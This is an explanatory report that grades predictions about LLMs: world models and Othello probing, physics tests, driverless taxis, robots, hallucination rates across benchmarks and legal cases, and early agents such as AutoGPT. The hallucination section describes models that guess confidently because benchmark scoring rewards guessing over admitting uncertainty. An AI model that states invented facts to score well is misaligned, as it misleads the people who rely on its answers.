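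In January 2025, LeCun told an audience in Davos that LLMs had a shelf life of "probably three to five years". According to the transcript of the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, he said that within five years "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore". He then seems to have limited this to their use as the central component of an AI system, but later in the session he said without that limit that LLMs would not be around in five years.

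LeCun's original forecast comes due in May 2028 and the Davos version by January 2030. He gave the two talks twenty months apart, and the final deadline moved by the same amount. But the "three to five years" he gave at Davos also allowed for January 2028, slightly earlier than his first date.

Limiting the forecast to central components makes it easier to defend. If a future assistant used an LLM only to turn its conclusions into sentences, and a different kind of system did the thinking, LeCun could reasonably say he had been right. Under the 2023 wording, he would have been wrong, because people would still be using an LLM.

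The forecast could come true early if reasoning models count as the replacement. Bitdribble's notes give some support for counting them, because they include the claim that putting a planner or a chain of thought on top of an LLM could solve the problem. It isn't clear whether that claim was LeCun's or the blogger's.

By LeCun's later description, however, reasoning models are the kind of system he expected people to abandon. When he spoke in Davos, four months after o1-preview came out, he still said that LLMs couldn't reason or do complex planning, and he dismissed attempts to add these abilities as bolting "some warts on them". He expected their replacement to have a mental model of the world, predict the results of its actions, and choose actions that meet a goal within fixed limits. He also thought that it probably wouldn't be generative in today's sense, and reasoning models are.

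In April 2026 LeCun was still arguing that LLMs are not the future. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he said human-like intelligence would need a new approach. This is different from the claim that nobody would be using LLMs, because it could be true even if everyone is still using them in 2028.

The forecast is *not yet due*. In December 2026, the leading AI systems are still LLMs that write one token at a time, including the ones behind that autumn's mathematical proofs. LeCun's alternative looks very unlikely to replace them in the roughly 17 months that remain.

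## Understanding the physical world

LeCun also expected LLMs to give way to something better because they learn about the world mainly from text. In 2023, people often mixed up three claims about this limitation. The first was that a model trained on text has no world model, an internal representation of how a situation works that a system can use to predict what happens next. The second was that such a model can't answer simple questions about everyday physics. The third and boldest was that LLMs can't lead to machines that act in the world, such as robots that load a dishwasher. LeCun's best-known physics example was proved wrong within about a year, but his doubts about robots have held up much better.

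### The table and the teenage driver

In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun gave the example of an object resting on a table. If someone pushes the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT 5000" would never learn it.

In the same interview, he asked why most teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours, when a self-driving car couldn't learn to drive properly with millions of hours of simulated practice. He answered that teenagers have already learned how objects move by watching the world for years. A new driver can predict what will happen if the car turns towards a cliff, while a system with no world model would have to drive off it thousands of times to learn the same thing.

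LeCun broadened the claim at a Paris conference in June 2023. Citi Newsroom, relaying a CNBC report, quotes him as saying that LLMs "don't have any understanding of the underlying reality" because they learn purely from text.

He later supported this with a calculation, which appears in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024. LLMs typically trained on about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second:

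16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

By this count, the child has received more than 50 times as much data as the LLM. But most of what the eye receives repeats what it received a moment earlier, while language is already compressed, as Fridman objected. Children born blind get far less data and still learn that a cup on a table moves with it.

LeCun's figures have also changed. The Decoder reports a later debate in which he put the child's total at about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much data as the largest LLMs are trained on. If the amounts are equal, the argument has to depend on the kind of data.

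By 2024, LeCun was also a little less certain. Asked whether a system could build a world model by predicting words, he answered "most probably no".

Melanie Mitchell, who was on LeCun's side in the Munk Debate, was more cautious than he was. In *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, Mitchell (2023) wrote that current AI systems seemed to lack the rich internal models that people use to imagine the results of their actions, but she considered it an open question whether existing methods could produce such models. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, was at the other extreme. Mitchell quotes him as calling text "a projection of the world" and saying that a network learns a world model by predicting text.

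### A network that had never seen a board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues had already tested a small-scale version of Sutskever's idea with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour.

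Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves, such as F5 and F6. They gave it no rules or picture of a board, and nothing in its input indicated that F5 is next to F6. They trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 games from human championships.

The copy trained on random games suggested an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was still 0.02%.

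Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. As the network processes a list of moves, it calculates thousands of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate program that learns to read something from these numbers, in this case whether each square is black, white or empty. The researchers tried a linear probe, which can only add up the activations with different weights, and a slightly more complex nonlinear one. The table gives each probe's lowest error rate across the network's layers.

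| Error rate | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal move suggested | 93.29% | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Square misread by linear probe | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Square misread by nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained network, but only about one square per board on the best trained one. If the probe were working out the board by itself from traces of the moves, it would have done well on the untrained network too.

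A network can contain information that doesn't affect its output, so Li and colleagues also edited the representation. They changed the activations until the probe read one chosen square as the opposite colour, then let the network finish its calculation. Suppose a row has an empty square, then a white disc, then a black one. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the edit turns the white disc black, that row has nothing to trap, and the move may become illegal.

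The network's suggestions changed to fit the edited board, even though the list of moves stayed the same. A network relying only on patterns in that list should have made the same suggestions as before. The change is much stronger evidence than the probe alone, because it shows that the network was using the representation to choose moves.

Neel Nanda and colleagues explained the linear probe's poor result in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They found that the network records each disc as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is. A linear probe trained to detect "black" did poorly because a black disc switches between "mine" and "yours" with every turn. A linear probe trained on "mine" and "yours" could read the board, and the researchers could control the network's moves simply by adding to or subtracting from its activations.

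*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. It matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, even without labelled examples, and found that different models had learned very similar features.

So predicting tokens can produce a world model, at least of a very small world. Othello is an especially easy case because the list of moves completely determines the board, whereas no amount of text completely determines what is in somebody's kitchen. Mitchell called the result a "fascinating proof of principle" but saw a "chasm" between it and Sutskever's claim about ChatGPT. The experiment also didn't test whether the model could explain the rules or adapt to new ones, as a person who understands Othello can.

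### Cities in the Atlantic

In October 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for something similar in real LLMs. They gave Llama 2 models the names of places and trained linear probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations. They did the same for dates, using inputs such as the names of historical figures. Because the probes worked fairly well, Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that LLMs learn "literal world models".

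Gary Marcus replied the same month in *muddles about models*. He accepted the results but rejected the conclusion, arguing that a correlation with location is not a map. The probe put dozens of North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean. He also pointed out that researchers had used much simpler methods to extract rough geography from text as early as 2009, since texts that mention Dallas often mention Austin too.

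That is a fair objection to treating the result as new. But it also weakens LeCun's argument, because it means ordinary text contains a good deal of information about the physical world that nobody wrote down as a list of facts.

Marcus's best objection came from Ernest Davis, who suggested asking the LLM for the distance between a city that the probe had misplaced and one it had placed correctly. If the LLM uses the map that the probe found, its answer should be wrong by a matching amount. Davis bet "very long odds" that it wouldn't be. He was right that a probe can't show whether an LLM uses what the probe finds, which is why the Othello researchers edited the board inside their model. But the LLM would fail Davis's test if it gave the correct distance, and it would be strange to count a correct answer against it.

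### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a model can predict almost perfectly and still have a badly wrong world model.

They explain why with a simplified version of the game Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. It gets an excellent score without keeping track of the board.

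Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at longer sequences of moves and used two tests. If two routes lead to the same place, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different places, it should allow at least one continuation after one route but not the other.

The researchers applied these tests to networks trained on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of Manhattan taxi rides. The real street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The networks suggested a legal turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route, and a probe could apparently read the taxi's location from their activations. But the networks did badly on both tests. The map the researchers reconstructed from a network's directions contained streets at physically impossible angles and flyovers that don't exist. The networks' directions also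 broke down when the researchers forced them to take detours.

This result shows that neither good predictions nor a successful probe is enough to establish that a model has a reliable world model. It leaves open whether predicting tokens can produce one. When Vafa and colleagues tested Othello networks, the one trained on random games passed and the one trained on championship games failed. The random games included strange positions that good players avoid, and the network trained on them saw nearly 180 times as many games. Both networks learned by predicting the next move, so the variety and quantity of data probably explain much of the difference.

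LeCun's claim that LLMs have no understanding of reality at all has turned out *mixed*. It was too strong about what training on text can produce, but nobody showed that the LLMs of 2023 had a reliable world model. Mitchell's cautious version has *held*.

### Questions about everyday physics

LeCun's prediction about "GPT 5000" has failed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, noted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 easily handled questions like the table example about a year after LeCun's interview. LeCun was probably right that few texts explain why an object moves with a table. But many stories mention someone bumping into a table and spilling a drink, and an LLM can work out the general rule from cases like these.

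One correct answer doesn't show a general grasp of physics, especially once the question is famous enough to appear in training data. Later models still had odd gaps. In Davis's 2024 test, o1-preview was weak at spatial reasoning. Another test represented physical ideas as abstract patterns on a grid, so that models couldn't rely on familiar wording. GPT-4o, o1 and an early Gemini reasoning model scored about 40 points below people.

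Video is harder for AI models. In June 2025, researchers at Meta, where LeCun then worked, released a test called Minimal Video Pairs. Each item has one question about two nearly identical videos with different correct answers. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both, so random guessing scores 25%. People scored 92.9%, and the best openly available model scored 40.2%. IntPhys 2, another Meta test from that month, tests whether a model can tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing while out of sight. People were almost always right, and most models did no better than chance.

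These results are good evidence that models that could discuss physics fluently in text often couldn't apply it to what they were shown. But the results are a year and a half old, so they are weak evidence about the best models of December 2026. The claim about everyday physics is *mixed*. It was wrong about simple questions in text but held for video until at least mid-2025.

### Taxis without drivers

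LeCun often compares language with driving. In May 2023, according to Northeastern Global News, he said that "text is easy" compared with driving a car in the real world.

In 2023, Cruise and Waymo were selling rides in San Francisco in cars with nobody at the wheel. Rodney Brooks, who has spent his career building robots, including thousands for factories, nevertheless declared on 1 January 2024 that no self-driving cars had been deployed (Brooks 2024). He has graded his own technology forecasts every January since making them in 2018. He had taken almost 40 rides with Cruise, and on the last one he briefly thought he was about to be in a terrible accident.

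Cruise's robotaxi business collapsed after an accident in October 2023. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which ran them over and then dragged them 20 feet as it pulled to the side of the road. California suspended the company's driverless service. The New York Times then reported that staff had to assist the cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that the figure included every request from a car, even though the car resolved many of them before anyone looked. He said that cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time, or about 1 to 2.5 minutes per hour.

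Brooks took this to mean that the cars were not driverless. Waymo hadn't clearly denied doing the same, so he assumed it did. He kept his forecast that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032.

He was right about Cruise, whose owner, General Motors, stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024. But Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, and in February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week across six American metropolitan areas. Its cars still send remote staff requests for guidance in confusing situations, though Waymo says the staff don't steer them.

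Whether the 2032 forecast has failed depends on whether a car that asks a person for advice counts as having a driver. Brooks had written that the whole point of driverless cars was economic, because a taxi company wouldn't have to pay a driver for each car. By that standard, occasional advice matters little if one person can look after many cars, and his forecast has *failed* by about eight years. If any human help disqualifies a service, the forecast is *not yet due*. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) calls the rate of human intervention the key measure from now on, which seems better than a yes-or-no definition.

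Some of his other forecasts did better, such as his correct prediction that more limited driverless services wouldn't reach ten major American cities before 2025. But the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quoted his warning that another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, might be just around the corner. He raised this only as a possibility, and it didn't happen.

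Waymo's success shows that AI can learn to drive, but it isn't much evidence against LeCun's view that LLMs can't learn enough about the physical world from text. The cars rely on cameras, other sensors and an enormous amount of real and simulated driving experience. Waymo's success also doesn't refute LeCun's point that people learn much faster, since he said a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours and Waymo needed far more.

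However, the 20-hour figure is misleading for the teenager too. At the rate used in LeCun's calculation, a 17-year-old has spent about 68,000 waking hours learning how the world works before the first driving lesson. LeCun accepts this, which is why he wants machines to learn from video. The fair comparison is with a model that gets 20 hours of practice in a car after long general training.

### Robots in factories and homes

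LeCun also likes to use household chores as examples. In 2024, he said that any ten-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher in one shot, and asked what AI was missing. In the debate reported by The Decoder, he still pointed out that no robot could do it.

Robots have made progress on simpler jobs, and BMW and Mercedes-Benz have tested humanoid robots in their factories. But even factory work requires high reliability. A robot that handled 95% of parts correctly would get all ten parts in a box right only about 60% of the time, if its failures were independent (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Factory work is also more predictable than dealing with a dinner table, because the robot repeats the same few movements in the same place and doesn't have to adapt to a different table each time.

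Google DeepMind's work on robots counts against part of LeCun's argument. The first Gemini Robotics model, from 2025, was a version of the general model Gemini 2.0 extended to produce physical actions as well as text. Robots running it could fold origami and pack a snack into a bag. LeCun had dismissed adding vision to LLMs as "basically hacks", arguing that it doesn't give them a real understanding of the world, but it has proved quite useful. Google DeepMind also used images and robot data, however, so its results don't contradict the claim that text alone is not enough.

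Brooks expected humanoid robots to play no significant role for at least 25 years from 2024. That forecast is *not yet due*, and a few factory trials are weak evidence against it. The claim that LLMs can't lead to machines that act in the world is *mixed*. LLMs have become useful parts of such machines, but nobody has built the domestic robot LeCun was talking about.

### What would count against LeCun

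LeCun has not softened his view. In April 2026, he told an audience at Brown University that current AI systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He also said that almost none of the agents people were building could predict the outcome of their own actions. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build systems that can make such predictions.

*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) gives the technical reason. An LLM can assign a probability to every possible next token because the number of tokens is limited, but nobody can do this for every possible next frame of a video. When a camera turns to show the rest of a room, even perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't be enough to predict the pattern on the carpet. LeCun thinks making a model predict such details is a waste of effort.

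His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One part of the system turns what it observes into a shorter, more abstract description. Another part predicts the description of whatever is missing or comes next, and training improves both together. The description can leave out the carpet and keep the positions of the furniture. LeCun compares this to the gas laws, which predict the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules. The main difficulty is preventing the system from giving everything the same description, which would make prediction trivial.

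This is a sensible research programme, and it could succeed even if LeCun is wrong that LLMs are a dead end. Two of his own examples would make good tests of that stronger claim. It would be strong evidence against him if a robot controlled by an LLM cleared an unfamiliar dinner table and loaded the dishwasher after a single demonstration, or if an LLM that had never controlled a car learned to drive as safely as a new driver with 20 hours of practice.

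The test is fair only if LeCun says in advance what counts as an LLM. In the 2026 conversation, he said that systems which generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best are "no longer pure LLMs". If every LLM that succeeds is reclassified as not pure, his claim can't be tested. A reasonable definition would include any model that learns mainly by predicting tokens and produces its output one token at a time, whether those tokens stand for words, images or movements of a robot's arm.

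## Will false statements go away?

In the summer of 2023, Mustafa Suleyman predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Emily Bender said of the problem, "This isn't fixable." Suleyman was wrong about the date. Bender is still right that every LLM makes some false statements, but by late 2026 the best models made far fewer, partly because they more often said "I don't know" instead of guessing.

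### A bet without terms

Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was running the chatbot company Inflection AI when he posted his prediction on X. Crovitz describes the replies in *AI gets accurate*. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked, "Bet?" Gary Marcus wrote that he had already offered Suleyman a $25,000 bet without getting an answer, and invited Yudkowsky to double it. Marcus later added that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as still getting things wrong 20% of the time.

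Only Marcus gives that definition. Crovitz reports no agreed terms, and there is no sign that anyone placed the bet. The 20% figure also means little without a specified set of questions, because a model can get one in a thousand questions about capital cities wrong but miss most questions about obscure people's birthdays.

Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington and co-wrote the 2021 paper that called LLMs "stochastic parrots". In an Associated Press article about whether hallucinations can ever be fixed (O'Brien, 2023), she argued that LLMs only ever make things up, because all they do is choose likely words, so their true statements are true only by chance. She accepted that tuning could make them right more often, but expected the remaining errors to be more obscure and so harder for readers to notice.

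In the same article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more hopeful. He had told an audience in Delhi that June that it would take "a year and a half, two years" to get hallucinations to a "much, much better place", and that people would no longer talk about them then.

LeCun based his view on his formula for how errors accumulate. A Japanese web page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, preserves a thread in which he wrote that training could make errors rarer, but "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely" while LLMs remain autoregressive. By September 2025, according to PPC Land, he was saying that LLMs "cannot be made factual". This is a stronger claim, since a newspaper can be factual even if it occasionally prints a mistake.

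### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

One explanation traces false statements to pretraining. A model that has read enough text rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model can learn that a date belongs at a certain point in a sentence with no way to work out which date, even if every statement in its training text was true.

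Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks, writing true statements and sorting true statements from false ones. They prove that, roughly,

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes.

Half the statements in the sorting task are true, so someone who guesses is wrong half the time. If a birthday never appeared in a model's training text, the model can only guess it. The formula then implies that nearly all such guesses will be wrong, which makes sense, since there are 364 wrong dates for each right one.

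"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how common it is for facts to be missing from a model's training text. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will not be in the sample. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining.

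Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead of making a false statement. Kalai and colleagues argue that this works poorly because most benchmarks give no credit for that answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked grade answers only as right or wrong.

Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs k points. A guess with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

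p − k(1 − p).

If a model's guess has a 20% chance of being right and wrong answers lose no points, guessing earns 0.2 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing averages 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, and the model should abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip) and 9 for 90%.

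SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, shows how much the scoring matters. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the test separates wrong answers from unattempted questions, and OpenAI ran its models on it without web browsing. The results below come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper. The last two columns apply the two scoring rules to these results.

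| SimpleQA | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if mistakes are free | Score if a mistake costs one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |
| A program that never answers | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary leaderboard would rank o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. With the penalty for wrong answers, a program that never answers scores higher than both models.

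Blaming benchmarks is a little convenient for OpenAI, since the company decides what its own training rewards. But the mathematics is a good reply to part of what Bender and LeCun said. It doesn't depend on a model choosing one word at a time, so a model of a different design that learned from the same text would have the same trouble with birthdays. Kalai and colleagues also say that hallucinations are inevitable only for models fresh from pretraining. Their example of a system that never hallucinates is a calculator with a list of known answers, which otherwise outputs "I don't know". That example is rather weak, because few people would pay for such a chatbot.

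### From 2023 to late 2026

SimpleQA came out in 2024, so legal questions are a better baseline for 2023 models. *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese commentary, cites a Stanford finding that leading LLMs hallucinated on 58% to 88% of legal questions. 張 presents the figures as current, but the study tested 2023 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

Progress after that was uneven. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new reasoning model o3 had a hallucination rate of 33% on a test of questions about people, compared with 16% for the older o1. Accuracy also rose, from 47% to 59%. Willison, in *36 posts tagged "hallucinations"*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that o3 made more claims overall, both right and wrong. Training that rewarded guessing would produce results like these.

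The testing firm Artificial Analysis has a harder test, AA-Omniscience, which covers fields such as law, health and business and subtracts points for wrong answers. When it launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they were right only marginally more often than wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2025). About a year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed a top score of 54 out of 100, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The improvement is probably larger than it looks, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

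The "hallucination rate" on the same page is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to get right, including those it left unanswered. The lowest is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, but this does not mean that 4% of all its answers were wrong.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable answered 22% of the questions wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the other 10%. By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the highest net score, was right about 59% of the time and wrong about 5%. Fable therefore gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini, despite being more accurate.

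Those questions were meant to be hard. In December 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of whether models get easy questions right every time. The best model, which wasn't Google's, did so on 92.4% of them, according to Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. It therefore got about one easy question in 13 wrong at least once.

### When a model can look things up

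Web search should help most with rare facts, because the model no longer has to remember them. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that basing answers on documents has made them more accurate, though not perfect. But a model can rely on a bad source. In December 2024, Google's AI search summary described a nonexistent sequel to the Disney film Encanto and gave a release date. The details came from a website where fans invent sequels.

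The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in October 2025 of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, in 20%.

OpenAI's own figures from two months later look much better. Aigazine reports that in tests designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of its claims wrong, and 5.8% of its responses contained a major error. The gap is probably partly because the broadcasters asked about news, which changes quickly, and partly because they tested free versions. OpenAI was also testing its own product, and it used another AI model to grade the responses. Even at 5.8%, a person who asked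 20 questions a day would get a response with a major error about once a day.

張 cites a much worse result from February 2026, when the best model in a study still hallucinated 30.2% of the time with web search turned on. The commentary doesn't name the study or describe its questions, so the figure is hard to interpret. Researchers often choose questions they expect models to get wrong.

### Invented cases and a misquoted politician

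In 2023, a lawyer made headlines by citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Willison hoped the publicity would stop other lawyers from making the same mistake, but it didn't. Damien Charlotin keeps a worldwide database of legal decisions confirming that someone gave a court AI-invented material, and it grew from 116 cases in late May 2025 to 168 by early July.

In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) puts the number at 1,598 by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, the penalty was more than $110,000 for citing 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. Voss describes all 1,598 as American, but the earlier figure is so close to Charlotin's worldwide count that the later one may be worldwide too. The article also isn't very careful with details, since its headline rate seems to belong to Argon, not Carbon.

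The steep rise doesn't mean models got worse. If the share of AI-assisted filings with invented cases fell by half but the number of AI-assisted filings rose tenfold, there would still be five times as many with invented cases. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Губайловский describes a Stanford study that retested 50 well-known weaknesses of LLMs on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half the weaknesses had practically disappeared, and the newest models almost never invented references. But many people don't use the newest models. Most of the American cases involve people without a lawyer, who often depend on free or cheap tools.

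Bender's warning about errors that are hard to notice has held up well. In May 2026, the New York Times corrected an article that had attributed a remark to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre. An AI tool had presented its summary of his views as a quotation, and the reporter hadn't checked it. Such an error is harder to notice than a made-up court case, which anyone can look up, because readers have little reason to check a quotation that matches a politician's real views.

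### How both sides can claim to have won

Suleyman's "by 2025" could mean the start or the end of that year, but his prediction failed either way on any ordinary reading of "largely eliminated". Under the 20% definition, he could cite GPT-5.2's 5.8%, and Marcus could cite AA-Omniscience, where the best models of November 2025 were wrong nearly as often as they were right. As of December 2026, the prediction is close to true for everyday questions put to the best models, but at least a year late.

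Altman's forecast is *mixed*. "Much, much better" is too vague to be proved wrong, but people were still talking about hallucinations in June 2025. Both men were developers promising results by a given date.

The word "hallucination" has also become less clear. Mike Caulfield, who writes about checking online information, complained in 2025 that it used to mean invented claims but now covered any error. In the old sense, Suleyman's prediction looks much better, since the newest models have almost stopped inventing references.

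"Fixable" can also mean different things. The mathematician Atsushi Suzuki argues in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that both sides have a point. If a fix means no false statements ever, Bender's claim has held so far, though by that standard encyclopedias aren't fixable either. If it means few enough errors for a particular job, the answer depends on the job. Bender blamed a "mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases", so she probably meant something closer to the second meaning.

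Traders on Manifold had the same difficulty with *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, a play-money market that quotes Bender. Its creator said the answer would be no if he could copy someone's prompt and get a hallucination, but yes if a reputable source reported a 95% reduction, and both could happen at once. At one point, traders put the chance of a yes at 8%. One trader argued that an AI that is right 80% of the time, wrong 0.1% of the time and otherwise says it doesn't know would be more useful than one that is right 99% of the time and wrong 1%. By that standard, hallucinations could count as fixed even if the model answered fewer questions.

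Bender's claim is *mixed*. When Gemini 4 Carbon gave a definite answer to those hard questions, it was right about 93% of the time, and it did not answer most of the others. A model that is right by chance could not do that, so her argument from architecture was too strong. LeCun's 2023 claim that nobody can eliminate the problem entirely has *held* so far. His later claim that LLMs "cannot be made factual" is *mixed*, because it is true only if "factual" means never wrong.

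## Autonomous agents

An LLM agent can act on a fact it has invented as well as mislead readers with it, for example by ordering stock from a supplier that doesn't exist. In spring 2023, enthusiasts expected LLM agents to run errands and even businesses within months. By the end of that year, researchers had published three tests on which the best LLMs failed about 85% or more of the tasks. Agents have since become very useful in software and research, though later than the enthusiasts hoped, and people still have to check much of their work.

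### AutoGPT

Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out. He described it as an attempt to make GPT-4 fully autonomous. Within a month, it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. The suggested example was "Entrepreneur-GPT", which was supposed to develop and run businesses to increase the user's net worth. The program then repeated a simple loop:

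1. It sent GPT-4 the goals, a list of available commands and some record of earlier steps.
2. GPT-4 answered with its reasoning, a short plan, a criticism of the plan, and one command, such as searching the web, saving a file or running code.
3. The program carried out the command, normally after asking the user for permission.
4. It added the result to the record and started again.

AutoGPT often produced a few sensible steps and then started repeating itself. The usual version of GPT-4 could take in only 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 words, and the record of earlier steps soon grew too long to fit. The program put older results in a searchable store and fetched the ones that looked relevant, but these often didn't show GPT-4 that it had already tried something, so it ran the same search again. The only check on whether a step had worked was GPT-4's own criticism.

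AutoGPT was also expensive to run. OpenAI charged 3 cents per thousand tokens read and 6 cents per thousand written, so a step with 6,000 tokens in and 1,000 out cost 24 cents. Fifty such steps cost $12, whether or not they achieved anything. Richards had warned users that AutoGPT might not do well in complex business situations, and asked them to share their results if it did.

The coding agents of 2026 run much the same loop as the agents of 2023, so the basic design probably wasn't the main problem. The newer agents can take in far more text than GPT-4 could, and their training includes a lot of practice at finishing long series of actions, which GPT-4's training mostly lacked.

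The 2023 expectation that working autonomous assistants would arrive within months turned out to be wrong. It was too vague to be much of a forecast, since few people said which tasks an assistant would have to do or how reliably.

### "Go make $1 million"

In June 2023, Suleyman proposed a much more specific test. *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (Shin, 2023) describes the task as turning $100,000 of seed money into $1 million. The AI would have to think of a product, write a business plan, find manufacturers and put the product on sale. Suleyman also set out the idea in a column for MIT Technology Review. Information Age's *A new Turing test should see if AI can make money* quotes him as wanting to know whether a machine can make "a meaningful impact in the world".

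The date Suleyman predicted is harder to establish than the test. Shin reports that he expected AI to pass within two years, by June 2025, and The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* also gives two years. But *Mustafa Suleyman*, from the unsigned prediction tracker Boys Who Cried AI, quotes him as saying five years, or by 2028, citing his book *The Coming Wave*. According to the reposted article *Mustafa Suleyman's AI predictions*, he said at Davos in January 2024 that AI would be able to create and run its own business within five years, or by January 2029. The two-year date is the best documented for June 2023, because Shin was writing that month.

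The goal is also ambiguous, since it could refer to revenue or profit. The instruction quoted by Analytics India Magazine is to "make $1 million" on a retail website within a few months. The Decoder takes this to mean profit. A shop that sells $1 million of goods at a 5% margin earns only $50,000, so an AI could pass the revenue version of the test and fall far short of the profit version.

### WebArena, GAIA and SWE-bench

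The three tests from 2023 had much more modest tasks.

| Test | Example of a task | Best result in 2023 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (July) | Plan a short driving route around Pittsburgh's art museums and save it in an online project | 14.4% (GPT-4) | 78.2% |
| GAIA (November) | Find how many patients a particular acne trial enrolled, according to a US government website | about 15% (GPT-4 with plugins) | 92% |
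| SWE-bench (October) | Fix a bug in a machine-learning library that let data reserved for checking leak into training | 2.0% (Claude 2) | not measured |

WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a site for sharing code. GPT-4 scored only 11.7% when the prompt allowed it to declare a task impossible, partly because it gave up on more than half of the tasks that were possible. The automatic marking was unreliable. Reviewers later found that it had accepted "45 + 8 minutes" when the right answer was 63 minutes.

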